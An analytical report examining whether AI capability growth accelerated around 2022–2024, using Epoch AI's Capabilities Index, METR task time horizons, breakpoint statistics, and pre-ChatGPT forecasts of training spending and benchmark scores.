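Nobody has managed to measure efficiency growth separately before and after 2022. But researchers can measure the combined effect of compute and better methods by testing finished models. The broadest measure of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), has risen almost twice as fast since spring 2024 as it did before. Because it has very little data from before ChatGPT, it is much better evidence about 2024 than about 2022.

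### How the index compares models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Scores on different benchmarks can't be compared directly, because 20% on a hard test may take more ability than 60% on an easy one. Exam boards solve the same problem, when students sit different exams, with item response theory, which estimates each student's ability and each exam's difficulty together. The ECI applies this theory to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

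Each model has a capability, C, which is its score on the index. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them with an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08, respectively. A model has to gain about 13 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 points on WeirdML.

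The formula also allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on the easy one and a newer model scores 80%, so the newer model is about 14 points ahead. The newer model scores 20% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is about 14 points above the model's capability. If a third model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, it is about 28 points ahead of the old model.

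The real calculation estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once, and it relies heavily on such links. Ho and colleagues developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They didn't use release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't assume that models improve over time.

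The index's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Because these two scores are fixed, they have no margin of error, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

### The short life of a benchmark

Most benchmarks saturate within a few years, and many recent ones within one or two, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. The percentages in the table are scores the formula predicts from Epoch AI's September 2026 capability scores, not test results.

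| Model and release | ECI | Expected on ARC-AGI | Expected on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.2 | 2% | 18% |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 136.6 | 14% | 33% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 72% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 162.5 | 97% | 80% |

On ARC-AGI, the expected score rose by 12 percentage points in the first eighteen months, 58 in the next eleven and 25 in the last ten. The index rose at almost the same rate in the second and third periods, but progress would appear to surge and then slow if measured by ARC-AGI alone. By June 2026, a model ten index points above Claude Fable 5 would have scored only about two percentage points higher on the benchmark.

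Faster progress also shortens the time each benchmark stays useful. At 8 points a year, the best models would take about nineteen months to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but at 15 points a year they would take less than eleven. Combining many benchmarks solves part of this problem, because harder tests can still measure progress after easier ones saturate.

But the index doesn't help much with old models. Developers in 2021 could only report results on tests that existed then, and running an early model on a modern test often gives no useful information. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was far more capable. The standard version of the index therefore leaves out every model from before 2023.

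### The break test

For its test of whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI relaxed its rules and extended the index back to December 2021. It accepted models from before 2023 with as few as three benchmark scores instead of four, though every early record-holder had at least four. This gave it 149 models up to December 2025, and 17 of them set a new record. It then searched for the date at which two connected straight lines best fitted those 17 records:

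| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.85x | 1.3x to 3.1x |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The broken line scored better than the straight line on both AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and BIC (47.0 against 50.4), which penalise extra parameters. The BIC scores imply a Bayes factor of 5.7, so someone who had thought a bend and a straight line equally likely should now put the chance of a bend at about 85%, if those are the only two possibilities. Epoch AI also resampled the records 2,000 times, and the broken line had the better BIC in about 80% of the samples.

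The evidence for the bend is good but not overwhelming. A single straight line already explains 94% of the variation in the 17 records. The AIC scores imply that the bend reduces the remaining error by 42%. For 17 models, BIC requires a reduction of about 28% and the stricter BIC3 requires 39%, so the bend only just passes BIC3.

Ho and colleagues show that a search can easily find an acceleration that isn't there. They simulated histories in which AI improved at a constant rate, then looked for a break after which progress was at least twice as fast. They found one in 38% of these histories on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. In the real data they also found a break in April 2024, but progress afterwards was 1.95 times as fast, just short of their threshold. Their method had no penalty for extra parameters, so its false alarm rate doesn't carry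 over directly to Epoch AI's test. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate further.

### What the test says about 2022

Only four of the 17 records came before ChatGPT:

| Model | Date | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 8 December 2021 | 104.0 | 82.3–109.5 |
| GLaM | 13 December 2021 | 109.0 | 89.1–116.2 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 28 January 2022 | 110.0 | 93.9–127.2 |
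| GPT-3.5 | 15 March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3–122.2 |

These models span just over three months. Taken at face value, the record rose 14.6 points in that time, or 55 points a year, which is far too fast to be a plausible long-run trend. All four intervals also overlap between 104.3 and 109.5, so the models could have been equally capable. The next record after GPT-3.5 was GPT-4, a year later, and ChatGPT came out in the middle of that gap.

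If the same 17 records are fitted with a breakpoint on the day of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the growth rate rises from about 6.8 points a year before the release to 12.1 after it. Adding this bend reduces the error by only 7% compared with a straight line. Even under AIC, the more lenient of the two scores, the reduction would have to be 11% to justify the one extra parameter. The data therefore favour a straight line, but they are too weak to rule out a bend at the start of the race.

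The 28 months before April 2024 are also a poor baseline for the race, because it was already under way for 16 of them. Those 16 months included the slowest growth in the series. The record rose by only 1.4 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to a new version of GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. The bend looks sharp partly because of this slow growth early in the race.

The timing fits a delayed effect only loosely. Models trained on hardware bought in response to ChatGPT should have raised capabilities mainly from mid-2024. The best estimate for the break is slightly earlier, and its interval runs from three days after GPT-4's release to well past mid-2024.

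### The arrival of reasoning models

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the previous record was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0. The smaller o1-mini raised it to 136.6, and the full o1 raised it to 142.7 in December. The record rose more than three times as much in the six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet as in the fifteen months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

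DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison, because the company built its reasoning model R1 from its ordinary model V3. V3 scored 133.1 and R1, released 25 days later, scored 139.7. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4.0×10²⁴ FLOP in total, only 18% more than V3. If the relationship between compute and capability that Ho and colleagues measured in Meta's models applies here, a gain of that size would otherwise have taken roughly five times as much training compute.

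In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether reasoning models could explain the acceleration. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures and compared how well they predicted later results. One was a straight line, and another was a line that could bend once. Five others sped up gradually, ranging from a gentle logarithmic curve to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. The last used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models.

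The measures were the ECI, METR's task time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2. On the first three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models performed best overall. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the gradually accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the study didn't establish a precise growth rate.

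"Reasoning" is also a loose label for several changes made within a few months. Developers began to use much more reinforcement learning, trained models to write out their working, and let them use more compute for each answer. Comparing dates can't separate the effects of these changes.

### Why the bend appears before the reasoning models

The best breakpoint falls five months before the first reasoning model, which is odd if reasoning models caused the bend. Part of the reason for the gap is that two connected lines can't represent a sudden jump.

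In September 2026, Epoch AI used separate trend lines to put growth at 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models and 6 points for record-setting non-reasoning models. When o1-mini came out in September 2024, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other, about nine months of progress at the slower rate. Extended backwards, the lines meet in about February 2024. A single trend line made of two joined segments would therefore tend to bend well before September 2024, even if nothing had changed until then.

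The ordinary models may also have sped up, however. The figure of 6 points a year covers GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and growth was very uneven over that period:

| Record-setting models without reasoning | Gain | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 1.4 points | 1.3 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 10.0 points | 11.3 points |

From April 2024, these models improved almost as fast as the reasoning models did later. Reasoning may therefore explain the jump in late 2024 but only part of the change in slope. The evidence is weak because the first row depends almost entirely on GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. If the score were at the bottom of that range, growth in the first period would have been about 6 points a year instead of 1.3.

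The split between ordinary and reasoning models is also rough. Epoch AI counted every model up to GPT-4.5 as ordinary, apart from seven named exceptions, and every later model as a reasoning model. The slower trend, for ordinary models, therefore ends in February 2025 and doesn't show how fast they would have improved since then if companies had kept concentrating on them.

### An arbitrary scale

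A bend in the index shows that capabilities accelerated only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. But this equality comes from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose. On that curve, improving from 50% to 80% on any one benchmark counts the same as improving from 80% to 94%. With another curve, the models could rank in the same order but have different distances between them.

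Steady progress would look like this bend only if a point in the upper part of the scale represented about half as much progress as one in the lower part. A slightly different curve probably wouldn't produce a distortion that large. Such a distortion is still possible, though, because the index mostly uses different benchmarks for early and recent models.

### Benchmarks that suit the models

People design benchmarks around what current models can almost do, because a test that every model passes or every model fails is of little use. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, but it can only choose from those that exist. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

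This could exaggerate the bend. If many of the harder tests added since 2024 reward long chains of reasoning, the index will increasingly measure the skill that reasoning models have most improved. The method also treats each benchmark as one item, even if it is similar to others. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, so adding many new mathematics tests would make mathematics count for more.

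The results for individual companies show that one number can't capture every skill. Anthropic's Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, than their overall capability predicts, and several do worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. Google's Gemini models show roughly the opposite pattern. Still, the single number predicts most scores quite well, explaining on average 81% of the variation on benchmarks with results for more than 40 models.

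Developers can also train for the tests. *State of play of AI progress*, an essay on the blog Interconnects, says that companies commonly pay thousands to millions of dollars for new training data that looks almost identical to the test questions. It argues that progress in the areas researchers measure is continuing at its old pace, and that companies solve whichever areas they concentrate on. Some of the scores in the index come from developers, who may report only their best results. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running some tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. Developers can still train for those tests, and Epoch AI accepts that it may overestimate some models as a result.

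### Code, mathematics and WeirdML V2

The three measures that accelerated are less independent than they seem. All of them rely heavily on programming or mathematics, and some tests, including FrontierMath, count towards both the ECI and the mathematics index. These subjects are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check whether a program runs or an answer is correct. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check, such as writing a good legal argument.

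WeirdML V2 is the only one of the four measures on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. The test also involves programming, but models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on these conditions. If that explains the result, the acceleration didn't even extend to all kinds of programming.

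However, the data for this measure cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the study could easily have missed a bend. Tests of unfamiliar tasks outside code and mathematics would provide better evidence, but they would need results for models from both before and after 2024, and Epoch AI says few benchmarks cover a wide enough range of models.

### A possible temporary gain

Even a real acceleration could be temporary. Companies initially used very little compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase it many times over without making training much more expensive. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their compute, it can grow only about as fast as the total, and progress might return to its earlier rate.

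In that case the bend would be a level shift spread over several years. There was no sign of this in the index by mid-2026. The record rose at 11.5 points a year between o1 and GPT-5, and at 14.9 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. Companies may have found further improvements to replace the early gains, or they may still have had room to expand reinforcement learning. These explanations imply different future growth, but they would look the same on the index until companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning.

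## Task time horizons since 2019

The Epoch Capabilities Index goes back only to December 2021, but the nonprofit METR has a series that starts with GPT-2 in 2019. METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, which it calls their time horizon. On METR's original tasks, horizons grew at about the same average rate before and after GPT-4. But the average after GPT-4 combines a year in which horizons barely grew with much faster growth from 2024.

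### How METR measures a horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model should complete about half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They timed professionals with about five years' experience and used the geometric mean time of successful attempts as each task's length. They had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks themselves. Each model attempted each task about eight times.

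The last step fits each model's results with a logistic curve, the S-shaped kind that the capabilities index also uses:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. Models' 80% horizons are typically four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a five-hour one.

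A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though AI agents usually finish several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across those tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The level of a horizon depends heavily on whom METR times. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's code, because they were unfamiliar with the code. As with training costs, the growth rate is more reliable than the level. Even so, METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the paper's main authors, says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

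### Four models and a gap between the tasks

The series has three models from before ChatGPT, plus GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training before the race began. The horizons below come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's original data, and the success rates come from Kwa and colleagues.

| Model | Horizon | Success on tasks of 1–30 seconds | Success on tasks of 1 minute to 30 hours |
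|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 2.4 seconds | 40% | Assumed to be 0% |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 8.9 seconds | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 36.3 seconds | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 98% | 23% |

METR began with tasks that take a minute or more, which were useless for measuring GPT-3. To extend the series backwards, it wrote 66 very short tasks, such as choosing the file most likely to contain a password. A model has a 25% chance of guessing correctly on some of these, so GPT-2's score of 40% isn't far above chance. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested substitutes that OpenAI describes as equivalent.

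The short tasks mostly take 2 to 15 seconds, and most of the longer ones take more than four minutes. METR has almost no tasks in the gap between them, where GPT-3.5's horizon of 36 seconds falls, so that estimate depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve. The rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 crosses the same gap and accounts for over three of the seven doublings between GPT-2 and GPT-4, so nearly half of the measured growth before the race comes from the part of the scale with the least data.

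METR also timed the two sets differently. For the short tasks, the clock started after people had read the general instructions. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This probably makes GPT-4's horizon look too long compared with GPT-3.5's, and growth before the race look too fast.

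### Growth before and after GPT-4

GPT-4's horizon was 135 times GPT-2's. That is 7.1 doublings in the 49 months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, or one every 6.9 months. Counting from the release of the full-size GPT-2 in November 2019 gives 5.7 months. METR uses announcement dates, so 6.9 is the more consistent figure.

GPT-5's horizon on the original tasks was 137 minutes, 25 times GPT-4's. The horizon doubled every 6.2 months on average between the two models. That is slightly faster or slightly slower than the growth before GPT-4, depending on which of the two dates is used for GPT-2.

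The average for the race years covers two very different periods:

| Period | Horizon | Length | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 2.4 seconds to 5.4 minutes | 49 months | 6.9 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5.4 to 9.2 minutes | 14 months | 18 months |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 9.2 to 137 minutes | 15 months | 3.8 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 5.4 to 137 minutes | 29 months | 6.2 months |

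The first and last rows alone show no bend. A line through all the models steepens sharply in 2024, but it was unusually flat in the first year of the race. GPT-4 was well ahead of the earlier trend, and later models took more than a year to improve on it much.

As with training compute, the result depends heavily on the value used for GPT-4. METR's 95% interval for its time horizon runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes. With the other values fixed, using the bottom of that range makes the doubling time fall from 8.2 months before GPT-4 to 5.0 months after it, a clear acceleration. Using the top makes it rise from 6.1 to 7.7 months, a slowdown.

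*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet was obviously more capable. On this view, the plateau could be noise. But the intervals exaggerate the uncertainty in comparisons between models, because all the models attempt the same tasks, and an unusually easy set would raise every model's horizon. The raw results also show a plateau. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo both completed 23% of the tasks in METR's main set of longer tasks, and GPT-4o completed 30%. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 completed 65%.

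Kwa and colleagues noticed that o3 was above the long-run trend, but with only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, they couldn't tell whether growth had really changed. Epoch AI later estimated a 40% acceleration starting in October 2024, six months after the bend in its own index.

Growth may also have sped up gradually. In a comment on METR's LessWrong summary, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before. On a curve of that kind through GPT-2 and GPT-5, the doubling time falls from 11 months to about 3. The curve reaches GPT-4o's horizon within six weeks of GPT-4o's release, and GPT-4's about nine months after GPT-4 came out, so it fits fairly well without a breakpoint. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also argues that different growth curves fit the data.

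### Faster growth on the revised tasks

In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks to 228, and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. It re-tested 14 models but kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times:

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Growth a year on the revised tasks |
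|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

The first row covers every year, including those in the other two, so the fall from 196 to 89 days doesn't measure the size of a bend. The last row's trend is the steepest because it leaves out GPT-4 and begins towards the end of the plateau.

Comparing models on either side of GPT-4 is fairer. The revised tasks lower GPT-4's estimated horizon from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and raise GPT-5's from 138 to 214 minutes. With these estimates, the doubling time is 7.6 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and 4.9 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so the two rates no longer match and growth is clearly faster in the race years.

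This is better evidence of a bend than the original tasks, because the revised set measures recent models more precisely. But the comparison combines old results for GPT-2 with new ones for GPT-4, and METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. METR resampled tasks and attempts but not models, so the interval leaves out the scatter among models that makes a bend hard to detect in a short series.

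### The March 2026 correction and the 16-hour ceiling

METR then found that its fitting procedure had mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves, which raised the horizons of the strongest models and lowered those of the weakest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

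The doubling times in the table predate this correction, so they are slightly too short, but the error hardly affects the bend. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it would lengthen an 89-day doubling time measured over two years by only three or four days.

A shortage of long tasks is a more serious problem. People have completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated the length of the rest. By its own analysis, about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The original set also had few tasks at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 between one and four hours, the range that covered most of the progress in 2025. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors explained that METR had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give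 acceptable error bars.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, shows how much the results now depend on details:

- METR's standard method gives a horizon of about 12 hours.
- Without the tasks that METR has made public, the horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at the type of problem they contain.
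- If METR counts every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the horizon falls to 9 hours. Better results produce a shorter horizon because the curve no longer has to allow for failures on easy tasks, so it can drop more steeply.

Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes before the correction. A 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of two months or less. The lower figure of 7 hours 11 minutes implies three to six months, depending on how much the correction reduced Opus 4.5's horizon.

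METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the revised tasks as nearly saturated. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If horizons had doubled every 89 days from Opus 4.5's level in November 2025, they would have reached 16 hours by about mid-April 2026, compared with October if they had doubled every 196 days. Horizons reached the limit of the test roughly when the faster trend predicted, but METR can't use the same tasks to measure whether that pace continued.

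### Why the lines before and during the race seemed to match

The steady seven-month doubling time puzzled some readers on LessWrong. One pointed out that successive models had improved for different reasons, including larger scale, human feedback, better data and reasoning, and that OpenAI had developed GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 when AI companies were much poorer and there was no race. It seemed too convenient to this reader that investment in those years had been just enough to put those models on the later trend. The reader suspected an error, a method that had accidentally produced the result, or selection, since people might have tried many measures and published only the one that gave a neat line.

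METR took some precautions against the second possibility. Its staff wrote the short tasks before seeing how any model performed on them, and removed only those that more than one person had failed. METR also fitted a trend to models from 2023 onwards using only the longer tasks. This trend roughly matched the results for earlier models when extended backwards. Its doubling time was 172 days, compared with 207 for the paper's full series, a difference within the margin of error. These checks don't rule out selection among different measures.

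Another reader found the pattern unsurprising because model size, training compute and efficiency had all been rising for years, so almost any measure of capability would rise with release date. A thick line on a logarithmic chart would also cover a lot of variation. Others compared the trend to Moore's law, the long-running regular increase in the number of transistors on a chip. The sceptic answered that investment in chips had been much steadier than investment in AI, and that chipmakers had treated Moore's law as a target.

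Training compute shows no clear bend at the start of the race, which supports the view that the match is unsurprising. The early and later models could fall on one line without a sudden change in spending growth.

The strongest reply was that the lines don't really match, because progress in 2024 was about twice as fast as before. The same person also doubted the GPT-2 and GPT-3 results, and said that GPT-3 wouldn't look wildly off trend with a horizon anywhere from 4 to 30 seconds. Those two horizons imply doubling times of 5.3 and 9.8 months, respectively, between GPT-3 and GPT-4. A baseline that uncertain could match almost any later trend, so the resemblance needs little explanation and is weak evidence that the race changed nothing.

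### What changed in 2024

People who accept the 2024 bend have compared its date with several possible causes. One LessWrong user found that a broken line fitted METR's record-setting models better than a straight one, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. In repeated fits with some models left out, the median breakpoint was April 2024, and the middle 90% of dates ran from the start of 2023 to May 2024. Epoch AI's date of October 2024 falls outside that range, and the choice between the April and October dates affects which causes look plausible.

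Training with human feedback came too early to explain the faster rise, since OpenAI was already using it in early 2022. Reasoning models fit Epoch AI's date well but arrived about five months after the April date. They also can't explain the first part of the rise. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model, had a horizon of 18 minutes in June 2024, and its October update had a horizon of 29 minutes. Horizons doubled about every three months from GPT-4o to that update.

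Reinforcement learning could still be responsible. Developers can use it without training a model to write out long reasoning, and some people suspect that Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kwa and colleagues likewise suggest that developers had begun training models to take many steps towards a goal. This explanation fits the dates best, but it is hard to test because companies haven't said when they started. Cleaner training data is another possible explanation, but companies haven't said when they started using it either.

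Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic is also a possible cause. OpenAI's horizon rose only from 8.6 to 9.2 minutes between November 2023 and May 2024, and Anthropic then reached three times that within six months. The timing fits this explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from competition and how much from Anthropic's methods.

The faster growth may be temporary if reinforcement learning caused it, and the same is true of the capabilities index. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, and METR will need longer tasks by then to detect it.

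## What forecasters expected before ChatGPT

Forecasts from before December 2022 give another baseline for judging whether AI progress sped up. The forecasters couldn't have known that ChatGPT would set off a race, although some already expected strong competition. Most forecasters underestimated both spending on the largest training runs and scores on AI tests. But test scores had already passed the forecasts by mid-2022, months before the race began.

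### Spending on the largest run

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, estimated when companies could afford enough compute to train an AI system that would transform the economy. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that spending would have to double about every six months, which Cotra thought fitted recent growth and the resources of companies such as Google. At that rate, spending would grow in five years from $1 million, roughly the cost of DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaStar, to $1 billion.

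The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The tournament's 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had strong records of predicting many kinds of events, and 89 experts on existential risk and related fields. They made their final changes to their forecasts on 31 October, thirty days before ChatGPT came out. Among other things, they predicted how much would be spent on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives their median answers.

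| Forecast | Largest run by | Predicted cost | Estimated cost at cloud prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | End of 2021 | At least $80 million | About $8 million (Megatron-Turing NLG) |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2025 | $1 billion | About $1 billion (Grok 4) |
| XPT superforecasters, October 2022 | End of 2024 | $35 million | About $400 million (GPT-4.5) |
| XPT experts, October 2022 | End of 2024 | $60 million | About $400 million (GPT-4.5) |

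Cotra worked from rental prices, so the last column uses cloud prices too. For Megatron-Turing NLG and Grok 4, we doubled the amortised costs, because costs based on cloud prices are on average twice as high.

Cotra's spending forecast was far too high at first, though it also covered models that companies never released. GPT-4 reached the $80 million level in August 2022, eight months later than she had forecast. By 2025 her forecast was about right. She had expected several companies to pay a few hundred million dollars for a training run that showed only promising research results, because they were excited about deep learning. On that view, budgets of this size didn't depend on a popular chatbot.

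In August 2022, after technology shares had fallen, she wrote that a billion-dollar training run by 2025 seemed "a little less likely" than before.

### Why the tournament expected so little

The superforecasters' median forecast was less than a tenth of the actual figure. Even their high-end forecast, $70 million, was below GPT-4's cost at cloud prices. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 while the tournament was still running, and the question included unreleased models, so the forecast was probably out of date before the tournament closed.

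The forecasters also expected slow growth after 2024, with spending doubling every 8.4 years. At that rate, it would pass $1 billion in the 2060s. Hadshar collected the teams' reasons:

- Training costs seemed to have been stuck at around $10 million for several years.
- Meta and Google were cutting costs, and one team thought the days of "easy money" might be over.
- Developers were short of training text, so one team thought GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla.
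- Companies might have been spending to show off, and might soon stop.

The second reason was sound at the time, since large cloud companies barely increased their capital spending in 2022 and 2023. Most forecasters multiplied the cost of recent projects by a modest factor. Those who gave higher figures looked at what companies could afford, as Cotra had, and some pointed to strong competition between rich companies.

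The forecasts are also based on little expertise. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered the questions on cost, chip prices and efficiency, and five or six of those experts specialised in AI. For chip prices, one team admitted that five of its eight members had used faulty data. By 2023, a dollar bought more computing power than the top of the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024.

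Extending the old trend would have come much closer. One team estimated that GPT-3 cost $4.6 million. Growth of 2.4x to 3.0x a year, which Cottier and colleagues found for models up to 2023, would have raised that to between $260 million and $720 million by the end of 2024. GPT-4.5's $400 million falls within this range. Those growth rates are partly based on GPT-4, so this isn't a true forecast, but it suggests that spending stayed on its earlier trend even though it surprised the forecasters.

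### Warnings about compute

In January 2022, Lohn and Musser warned that the growth in AI's demand for computing couldn't last. Their warning isn't useful evidence that the race prevented a slowdown, because they were writing about a much steeper trend than the one frontier models actually followed. According to their brief for CSET, a Georgetown centre, compute for record-breaking models had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grown 11.5x a year. They calculated that by the end of 2025 a single model on that trend would need every GPU in every data centre for three years. They expected cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties to end such growth well before then.

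They were right about that trend. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after GPT-3, the largest run in July 2025 would have taken about 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 190 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. They also suggested that the slowdown might already have begun, and their own figures support this, since 600,000-fold growth between 2012 and 2020 averages about 5x a year. Growth of 4x to 5x a year during the race is therefore compatible with their argument, and doesn't show that the race sustained a trend they expected to end.

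Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* applied a similar argument to a more realistic trend in 2022. Training compute had been doubling every six months, or growing 4x a year, compared with about every 20 months before deep learning, which is roughly the pace of Moore's law. The faster growth depended on rising budgets, which can't outpace the economy forever, so Epoch AI argued that it couldn't continue for many years. If growth had returned to the pace of Moore's law after GPT-4, the record in July 2025 would have been only about 2.6 times GPT-4's compute, but Grok 4 used 24 times GPT-4's compute. A few more years of 4x growth don't contradict Epoch AI's argument, though.

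### MATH and MMLU in 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley whose group created the MATH test, commissioned forecasts of AI scores on four benchmarks. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, and each question had a $5,000 prize pool. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported the first results:

| Test | Best score in August 2021 | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result |
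|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, up to postgraduate level) | 44% | 57.1% | 68% |

Forecasters had considered both results very unlikely. They had expected MATH scores to reach 52% in June 2025, but Google's Minerva model nearly reached that score three years early. ChatGPT came out five months after these results, so the chatbot race can't explain either one.

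The forecasters were more accurate on the other two tests. AI improved somewhat faster than they expected at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat more slowly at classifying images altered to fool it.

The MATH result also depended on luck. Google released Minerva on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecasters would have looked too optimistic if the question had closed a day earlier.

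Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had simply done a poor job. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could give, which may have made some of them look overconfident. But Eli Lifland, one of them, said Minerva's score would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 for an unrestricted forecast of MATH scores in 2026. Four years before that date, Minerva's score was already around the 75th percentile of the forecast.

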